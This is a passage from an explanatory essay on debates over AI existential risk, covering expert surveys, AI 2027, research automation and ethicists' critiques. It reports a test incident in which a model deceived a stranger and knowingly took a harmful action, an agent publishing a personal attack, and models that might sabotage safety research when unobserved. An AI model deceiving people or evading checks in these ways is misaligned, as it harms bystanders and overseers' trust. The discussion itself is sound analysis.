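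Ordinary testing gave little warning. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it rated the model's behaviour in its alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in the institute's scenarios Mythos 5 attempted delivery more than seven times as often. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 often used up its working memory before the challenge ended.

### What each side makes of the misbehaviour

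A doomer can point out that Mythos 5 treated deceiving a stranger as a way to finish its task, and that this took no malice. This fits the premise that almost any goal can give a capable system reasons to treat people as obstacles or tools. In *Claude Mythos*, a reading of Anthropic's report on an earlier Mythos model, Zvi argues that better everyday behaviour doesn't remove the danger, because people give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less. The best-behaved model yet can therefore also be the one whose failures do the most damage.

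Sceptics can see the same events as an engineering failure. The institute connected an AI built for difficult tasks to the internet, disabled its safeguards and sometimes gave it a puzzle with no permitted solution. People then caught the attack, studied it and changed the test. No agent tried to break out of the sealed environment that separated it from the institute's other systems.

The incident supports the doomers' warnings about ruthless problem-solving more than their warnings about the alien preferences in the story of Mink. Mythos 5 pursued the goal its testers had given it, with far too little restraint, and showed no sign of a strange goal of its own. Such problems also occur outside official tests. Anthropic cites an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer after he rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts.

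### AI that does AI research

Many forecasts of superintelligence assume that AI will speed up its own development, with each generation of models helping to build the next. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

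OpenAI measured only short tasks that its researchers had chosen to delegate, and long projects are harder than the short tasks they contain. If a project needed five tasks in a row and an agent had a 46% chance of completing each, it would finish the project unaided about 2% of the time. In practice a person would fix the failures, which is one reason companies still need researchers.

The tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it speeds up the rest. Suppose AI instantly did a share s of a laboratory's work and people did everything else at their old pace. The laboratory would work

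1/(1 − s)

times as fast. With s at 46%, that is only 1.9 times. At 90% it is ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. (OpenAI's 46% isn't a share of all its research, so the first figure is only an illustration.) Sceptics can therefore say that a few stubborn tasks, such as choosing what to investigate, will hold everything back. Doomers can answer that the success rate doubled in seven months, and that the largest acceleration would come suddenly, as the last human tasks disappeared.

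In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that AI systems had become good enough to automate a major part of AI research, and that most people he met at leading labs now did all their programming through AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the acceleration by asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules.

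Nobody knows how much faster AI would improve if machines did all the work of developing it. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has begun to measure automation by rating over sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 according to how far current systems automate them.

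### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains why even rapid progress in AI might not change the world rapidly. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that its effects will depend on slow changes in institutions. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

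Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and getting those products adopted across the economy. A new model can improve overnight, but a hospital has to test it, train its staff, reorganise their work and decide who is liable for mistakes. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Electric motors likewise did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

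Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it only occasionally, so it assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They also distrust benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers spend much of their time on work that no exam measures.

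Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. An AI gets much of its power from the permissions, money and machines that people give it. Companies can limit these, audit what systems do and keep people in charge of important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control.

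They therefore prefer resilience to restricting who can build AI. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster, so making the model safer will not stop fraud. Email filters and bank checks work whichever model wrote the message. Restrictions also become harder to enforce as AI becomes cheaper to build, and they may leave a few companies in control of systems everyone depends on, so that one failure does enormous damage. Resilience means expecting some failures and preparing to limit them, for example by reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening computer security.

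Narayanan and Kapoor later narrowed their dispute with several of the forecasters behind "AI 2027" in a joint 2025 article for Asterisk. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a few years, but they doubted that it would arrive so soon. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in their newsletter Normal Tech, argues that most tests of automated research cover narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. In two case studies on unpublished research questions, AI agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results.

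### How the theory fared in 2026

The July incident fits the case for resilience quite well. Network monitoring and a careful human reviewer stopped an attack that the model's training had failed to prevent. UK AISI's remedies were ordinary security measures too, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. The theory also fits the failures in open-ended research, where progress depends on judgment that is hard to score.

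Programming has changed very quickly, if the people Clark meets are typical of the industry, and that fits less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly. They could reply that software is an easy case, because programmers can test code immediately and no regulator has to approve it. Hospitals and courts may still take decades to change.

Their confidence that warning signs will come early is harder to defend. They argued that an AI which followed its instructions in absurdly destructive ways would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Mythos 5 did fail in a test, but only after Anthropic had deployed it in June, and the tests before deployment had found nothing as alarming.

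Doomers' more basic reply is that slow adoption offers little protection if the danger begins inside an AI company. OpenAI can give its own researchers a new model without waiting for hospitals to reorganise. If that model helps build a better one, the cycle could continue however slowly other organisations adopt AI. UK AISI drew a related lesson from the incident, that capable agents with privileged access inside an organisation can cause harm even if nobody misuses them. Resilience also depends on society surviving each failure and learning from it, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that society would survive the first failure of a superintelligence.

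This reply shows that slow adoption alone is not a reason to feel safe. But it depends on AI research becoming almost fully automated, and the evidence on that is mixed. It also depends on the resulting system being able to use its intelligence to gain power, despite the people and security measures in its way. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to think this would be difficult, but those reasons come from experience with technologies that did not act to evade human control.

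### What an incident can and cannot tell us

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that present training methods would give a superintelligence lethal goals. Then the July incident happens. If they think such an incident was twice as likely in a world where that is true, they should raise their estimate to

(0.2 × 2)/(0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1/3.

If they think the incident was equally likely either way, perhaps because badly designed tests make any ambitious agent misbehave, they should stay at 20%. The incident can't settle which of them is right. That depends on how closely a superintelligence would resemble Mythos 5, and no superintelligence exists for comparison. A far more capable system might be much better at judging what its operators would permit, or at inventing excuses.

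Good behaviour is often even weaker evidence. When UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research, it found the results encouraging but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. If a dangerous model would pass such a test 90% of the time and a safe model would always pass, a pass should lower a 20% estimate of danger only to about 18%. Repeating the test would help little if the dangerous model recognised it every time.

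Incidents are much better evidence about the systems people use now. The replays showed that a leading model could identify an action as harmful and take it anyway, and that its developer's release tests had not revealed how often it would do so. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away has reason to fix these problems before giving such models more access to computers and money.

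## Expert surveys and forecasts of extinction

Every p(doom) is a judgment, because nobody has built a superintelligence and there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds of extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work them out. Researchers have instead collected judgments from people who build AI and from people with a record of accurate predictions. Others announce their own estimates or write detailed scenarios.

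Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. That may explain why some of them are unworried, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. People who find an argument weak at first seldom study it further, so those who know it best will tend to be those it persuaded.

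### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 2,778 replies. The survey was the largest of AI researchers up to that time, but it is now three years old and records what respondents thought within a year of ChatGPT's release.

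Grace and colleagues asked some of these researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates raised the mean, so the median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thought.

Other researchers received slightly different questions.

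| What researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

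The first and third rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median was twice as high when the question mentioned loss of control, and the difference between the means is too large to be due to chance. Each researcher saw only one of the first three questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

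Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked another group about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

About 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction, so the survey doesn't divide researchers neatly into optimists and doomers. It is also unclear how much of the 5% is literal extinction. In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts accepts that some respondents had other disasters in mind, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

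Advocates have sometimes cited the survey year with the more alarming result. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a 2022 survey in which 48% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, the share was 38%. Answers to the questions about extinction hardly changed between the two years, so the drop is weak evidence that researchers had become less worried. The 2023 survey is still the better one to quote because it is larger and more recent.

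### Who answered the email

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. About 58% of those who answered the question on long-run outcomes gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, which is about one in twelve of everyone contacted. The claim that most AI researchers hold this view therefore depends on the people who didn't respond having similar views to those who did.

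Some AI researchers worried that the results of the AI Impacts survey leaned towards alarm, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article also noted that AI Impacts had received some of its money from Open Philanthropy and other funders that promote effective altruism.

AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered everyone $50, and that 95% of those who began the survey reached the last page. Its best evidence is that the median was also 5% among researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction. In the journal version, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that most demographic groups responded at similar rates. Researchers who had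 studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than others and gave higher estimates of the risk, so this bias probably made the results less alarming.

These checks can't rule out every kind of bias, but they make it hard to dismiss the 5% median as the work of a few activists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports much higher estimates from the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. The organisers asked a nearly identical question before the talks began, and the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Some of the difference may be due to two more years of AI progress and a small change in wording, but the audience was also heavily self-selected.

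### How 3% and 5% can both be true

In April 2026, Nature published an article by Elizabeth Gibney on whether the increasingly loud warnings of AI doom were realistic. It reported that only about 3% of AI scientists named existential risk as their greatest worry. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) took this as proof that public discussion differed sharply from expert opinion.

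In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Ananya Karanam describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers. Her team asked them an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

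The headline in Intelligibberish misstates this result. The researchers were naming their greatest worry, so the 3% excludes anyone who worries a good deal about extinction but more about misinformation. Similarly, only 4.5% of the answers mentioned bias and 1.3% mentioned environmental damage, but that doesn't mean the other researchers dismiss those problems. The survey also had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%) and for human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these account for at most 8.4% of the answers, since one answer could fall into several categories.

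The same researcher can therefore contribute to both findings. Suppose she thinks AI is certain to spread false information and has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. If asked what worries her most, she may well name false information, which she already sees every day. Grace and colleagues found this pattern in their 2023 survey. When they asked how much concern various AI problems deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other problem.

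Rankings of AI risks also depend on the question asked. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on only 27% of the lists. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth when specialists rated each risk's severity.

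The London survey's 3% figure shows that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first, contrary to the impression that news coverage can give. But it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. The survey's sample is also probably less reliable than the one behind the 5% figure, since AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%.

### Since 2023

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey, which covered policy, wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% chose faster progress. Opinion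 has probably moved towards caution, but the two surveys used different questions and different respondents, so the size of the change is uncertain.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. Their 10% is not an independent estimate, because language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about p(doom). It may reflect what people have published more than the danger itself.

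### Experts against superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but few have any record as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to correct for this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on existential risks. The superforecasters had a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics.

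According to EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*, 169 experts and superforecasters exchanged evidence and arguments for four months and could earn money for persuading the other group. At the end, the median expert still gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. These figures cover extinction from any cause, although EA Crux Project presents them as estimates for AI. For AI alone, the superforecasters' median was about 0.4%, and the experts' was again several times higher.

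Intelligent people can argue for a long time without moving closer together, even if none of them is stubborn. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 6%, and both learn something that they agree is twice as likely if humanity is doomed as if it isn't. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, the first should move to 2% and the second to about 11%. They agree about the evidence, but their estimates are further apart than before. Debate closes such a gap only if it changes people's starting points or shows that one side has misread the evidence.

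The starting points probably differed because forecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened, while experts in existential risk begin with how a catastrophe might unfold. Humanity has never gone extinct, and many of the experts chose the field because they already found such a scenario convincing. Nobody would learn the answer before 2100, so events couldn't settle the argument either.

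The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their low estimate seriously, but they earned that record on questions that were resolved within months or a few years. Most of those questions concerned elections, wars and prices, which have many historical precedents. Their skill may not carry over to forecasting the effects of a technology without precedent.

The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks more questions whose answers can later be checked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel launched in June 2025 and completed three surveys, on AI progress, scientific discovery and the adoption of AI. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. LEAP won't produce a tested p(doom), but its results could show which groups best understand the pace of AI.

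The panel's results also show how easily a forecast can be misreported. Members considered several scenarios for 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average estimate for the rapid-progress scenario was 23%. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented such results as the probability of each scenario, then corrected its report after readers objected. A scenario's expected share of the panel can differ from its probability, because someone could be sure that 23% of members will choose the rapid scenario and also sure that those members will be wrong.

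Forecasts over short periods can be quite good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey whose participants had predicted scores on five tests related to AI research. The median prediction was mostly accurate. Three quarters of the participants had also given more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so a high p(doom) is compatible with sober judgment about next year's AI. Their accuracy doesn't show that they are right about extinction, since predicting a test score mainly requires extending a trend.

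### What named people have said

Individuals' public estimates are less comparable than they sound. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton has put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says at least 10% and calls that "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70%.

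Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, has avoided giving probabilities in his recent statements. In September 2026, days after Hubinger's warning made headlines, he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November, Forbes Australia reported that he had told an audience in Toronto there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

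| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | One in five to one in three | AI extinguishes humanity | No fixed date |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Paul Christiano | "High risk", no number | AI takeover | Within three years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported |
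| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

The period a forecast covers can matter more than the percentage. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while Williams's 70% over three years is about 33% a year. The 2023 survey's median of 5% within 100 years is about 0.05% a year, a twentieth of Hubinger's rate, even though 5% and 10% look close. These calculations assume the same risk every year, which few forecasters believe, but they show why an estimate without a date is hard to use.

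A takeover might leave most people alive, so Christiano could believe everything he said in Toronto and still have a lower estimate of extinction than Hubinger. Williams's 70% assumes that governments don't act, so if he expects them to act, his overall estimate could be far lower.

A list like this can't replace a survey, because journalists report a researcher's p(doom) when it is startling, and a researcher who privately thinks the risk is 0.5% has little reason to announce it. The list does show that some people with detailed knowledge of the most advanced systems are seriously afraid, including Hubinger, who was still employed to prevent the outcome he warned about.

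### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of AI doom, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about how AI might develop from 2025 onwards. AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The story has a "race" ending, in which companies keep going and humanity loses, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

The group, which included former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on trends in AI progress, war games and comments from experts. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would follow from the period before, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They added the second ending to show how things could also go well from roughly the same starting point.

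Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and 2029 a 10% chance, and spreads the other 55% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls after 2029.

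The AI 2027 scenario is specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. They were grading their own work, but the result was unfavorable to them. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid climb to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

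Their forecasts then moved much earlier during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They defined this as AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

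The main reason was a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that scores on a combined set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The part due to AI is then

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72,

so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of their scenario.

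Both numbers in the formula are uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 for the overall acceleration, and estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. At 1.1, AI would contribute a speed-up of only 8%. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but left the evidence out of its public report.

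The November update reflects both well and badly on the forecasters. They changed their minds quickly and publicly when they saw new evidence. But three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%, so its predictions for next year may not be much better.

Others who take the risk very seriously expect more time. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world and had at least doubled the pace of science. He couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months, and thought governments should prepare for both early and late dates. The interview preceded METR's study, which might have changed his estimate.

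*AI 2027* mostly forecasts what AI will be able to do. The deaths in its worse ending also depend on the premise that alignment fails, so a correct date for those capabilities would not settle whether AI will kill anyone. Faster progress in coding supports that premise only indirectly, by leaving less time for safety research.

### The pull of a good story

People find a detailed scenario easier to believe, even though added detail makes it less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either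 is alone. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 seem to have made the same mistake when a question mentioned loss of control.

*AI 2027* contains many such details. Each extra step lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, as with the five premises behind Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction. But a reader who finds every step plausible can easily conclude that the ending is probable.

Kokotajlo and colleagues can fairly answer that they called the scenario one of many possible futures. Its exact course was always very unlikely, as is the exact course of any particular war or election. The total probability of all the routes to the same ending matters more, and one weak step in one route doesn't lower that total much. Readers can learn from a scenario that a disaster is conceivable and which steps to watch, but they need other evidence to estimate how likely the disaster is.

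### Is a bad number better than none?

Forecasters can't build a track record on human extinction, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction. The next best test is how well AI researchers predict progress in AI, and their long-range forecasts have been poor. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's model solved one of the prize problems, the Navier-Stokes problem, within three years. The error suggests that dangerous capabilities might arrive sooner than the researchers expected. It doesn't show whether they also underestimated the chance of extinction, which depends on how such systems behave and what people do about them.

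The estimates may also be much less precise than they look. In a study related to the tournament, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. One group answered in per cent. The other first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly a million times lower.

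AI Impacts doubts that its 5% figure hides a tiny number of this kind. It argues that a researcher whose real guess was one in a million would probably have typed 0% or 1%. It also points out that those who had thought most about the subject gave answers similar to or slightly higher than the rest. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why changing the format had such a large effect on the graduates.

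AI Impacts also replies, more generally, that people can't avoid guessing. Any decision to hurry or restrain a technology depends on some view of the danger, stated or not. Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk of extinction but do harm as bad as eight million deaths. Halving a risk of 0.2% would save eight million of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation. A minister who rejects the rule because the harm outweighs the benefit is therefore acting as though the risk is below 0.2%, even if she says that nobody can know the number. Stating the figure at least lets other people ask how she arrived at it.

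This reply is right, but it justifies only a rough estimate. The minister needn't decide whether the risk is 2% or 20%, because the rule in the example is worth having either way. More drastic choices require more precision than anyone has, since no survey or forecasting panel can reliably distinguish a 5% risk from a 20% one. In Bostrom's basic model, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, people alive today should want to launch superintelligence at once if the initial risk is 5% and to wait if it is 20%.

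## The ethics critics' case from texts, funding and interests

While forecasters argue about how likely extinction is, many AI ethicists examine what the people raising the alarm have written, where their ideas come from, who pays them and what they stand to gain. This approach first reached a wide audience in March 2023, in a dispute over an open letter.

### The pause letter and the researchers it cited

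On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In its open letter, which appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the institute asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Bengio and Musk were among more than 2,000 early signatories. Some of the other signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that these included the names of China's president, Xi Jinping, and the sceptical AI pioneer Yann LeCun, and that the institute then began checking new signatures.

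The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper which argued that language models string likely words together without understanding them, and that bigger models would absorb more prejudice from their training text and use more energy. A dispute over that paper had ended Timnit Gebru's job at Google. Three days after the letter came out, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the use of their work in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They liked some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI does now.

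Their own list of harms included exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies document their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted to give a say to the people most affected, such as migrants who face automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output.

The critics also looked at who funded the institute. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the reply, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the largest listed donor, with about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer. Musk had also set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and a pause would have given it time to catch up with OpenAI.

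All this is a good reason to distrust Musk's motives, but a much weaker reason to distrust Bengio, who had no rival company to protect. The reply was also a little unfair to the letter's signatories, who had asked whether we should automate away all jobs and insisted that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. Gebru and Bender agreed with that last point, and only added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money shouldn't make these decisions either.

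One footnote in the reply hinted at the argument that followed. The letter had cited eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, as an example of a "potentially catastrophic" technology that society had rightly halted. The letter was not endorsing eugenics, but "potentially" is an odd word for a practice that led governments to sterilise people by force, and Gebru and colleagues thought the choice revealing.

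### Seven ideologies in one acronym

A year later, Gebru and Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), a full account of the ideology they saw behind such letters, in the journal First Monday. They began by asking why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they looked for the answer in the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of projects and their funders, and historical research on eugenics and related movements.

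The letters of the acronym stand for seven sets of beliefs. The definitions below largely follow Ozy Brennan's critical essay in Asterisk.

| Letters | Ideology | Main idea | Associated figure or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957 |
| E | Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and create new, posthuman kinds of mind | Max More, a founder of the movement |
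| S | Singularitarianism | People will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon | Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* |
| C | Cosmism, in its modern form | Much the same as extropianism | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* |
| R | Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and hold truer beliefs | Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong |
| EA | Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good | MacAskill |
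| L | Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Bostrom and MacAskill |

Gebru and Torres think these movements belong together because they share ancestors, members, donors and a picture of the future in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. They call the two outcomes sides of the same coin, since a machine would have to be almost godlike to produce either. They conclude that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even though many engineers in it do not hold them. Globaia, in a letter-by-letter guide to the paper, likewise stresses that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas.

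Brennan grants in Asterisk that the acronym has some use. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligence descended from ours should spread to the stars. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI is responsible for deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

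In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one manifesto from each of three camps: *The Problem* by Yudkowsky's institute, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

| | Yudkowsky's institute | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The future** | Misaligned AI could wipe out humanity | Technology brings growth and abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
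| **Who should have power** | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities that AI affects |
| **What to do about AI** | Halt it or limit it strictly | Build it without restraint | Refuse harmful systems, even if they work |

The doomers are closer to DAIR than to Andreessen on whether anyone should be free to build such systems. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that three manifestos can't show what every member of a camp believes, but they are enough to show that "TESCREAL" does not name a single programme. The people grouped under the acronym don't think of themselves as allies either. Goertzel, the cosmist in the table, accused effective altruists of manipulating the media in September 2026.

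The claim that these ideologies drive the race is harder to test. Gebru and Torres can show that founders and early investors held some of the beliefs, and OpenAI and Anthropic quite likely would not exist in their present form without them. But profit also explains a good deal. Google, Microsoft and several Chinese companies joined the race for ordinary commercial reasons, and in 2023 Gebru and colleagues themselves attributed it to "the profit motive". Showing that ideology was decisive would require some idea of what the industry would have done without it, which quotations cannot provide.

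### Descent from eugenics

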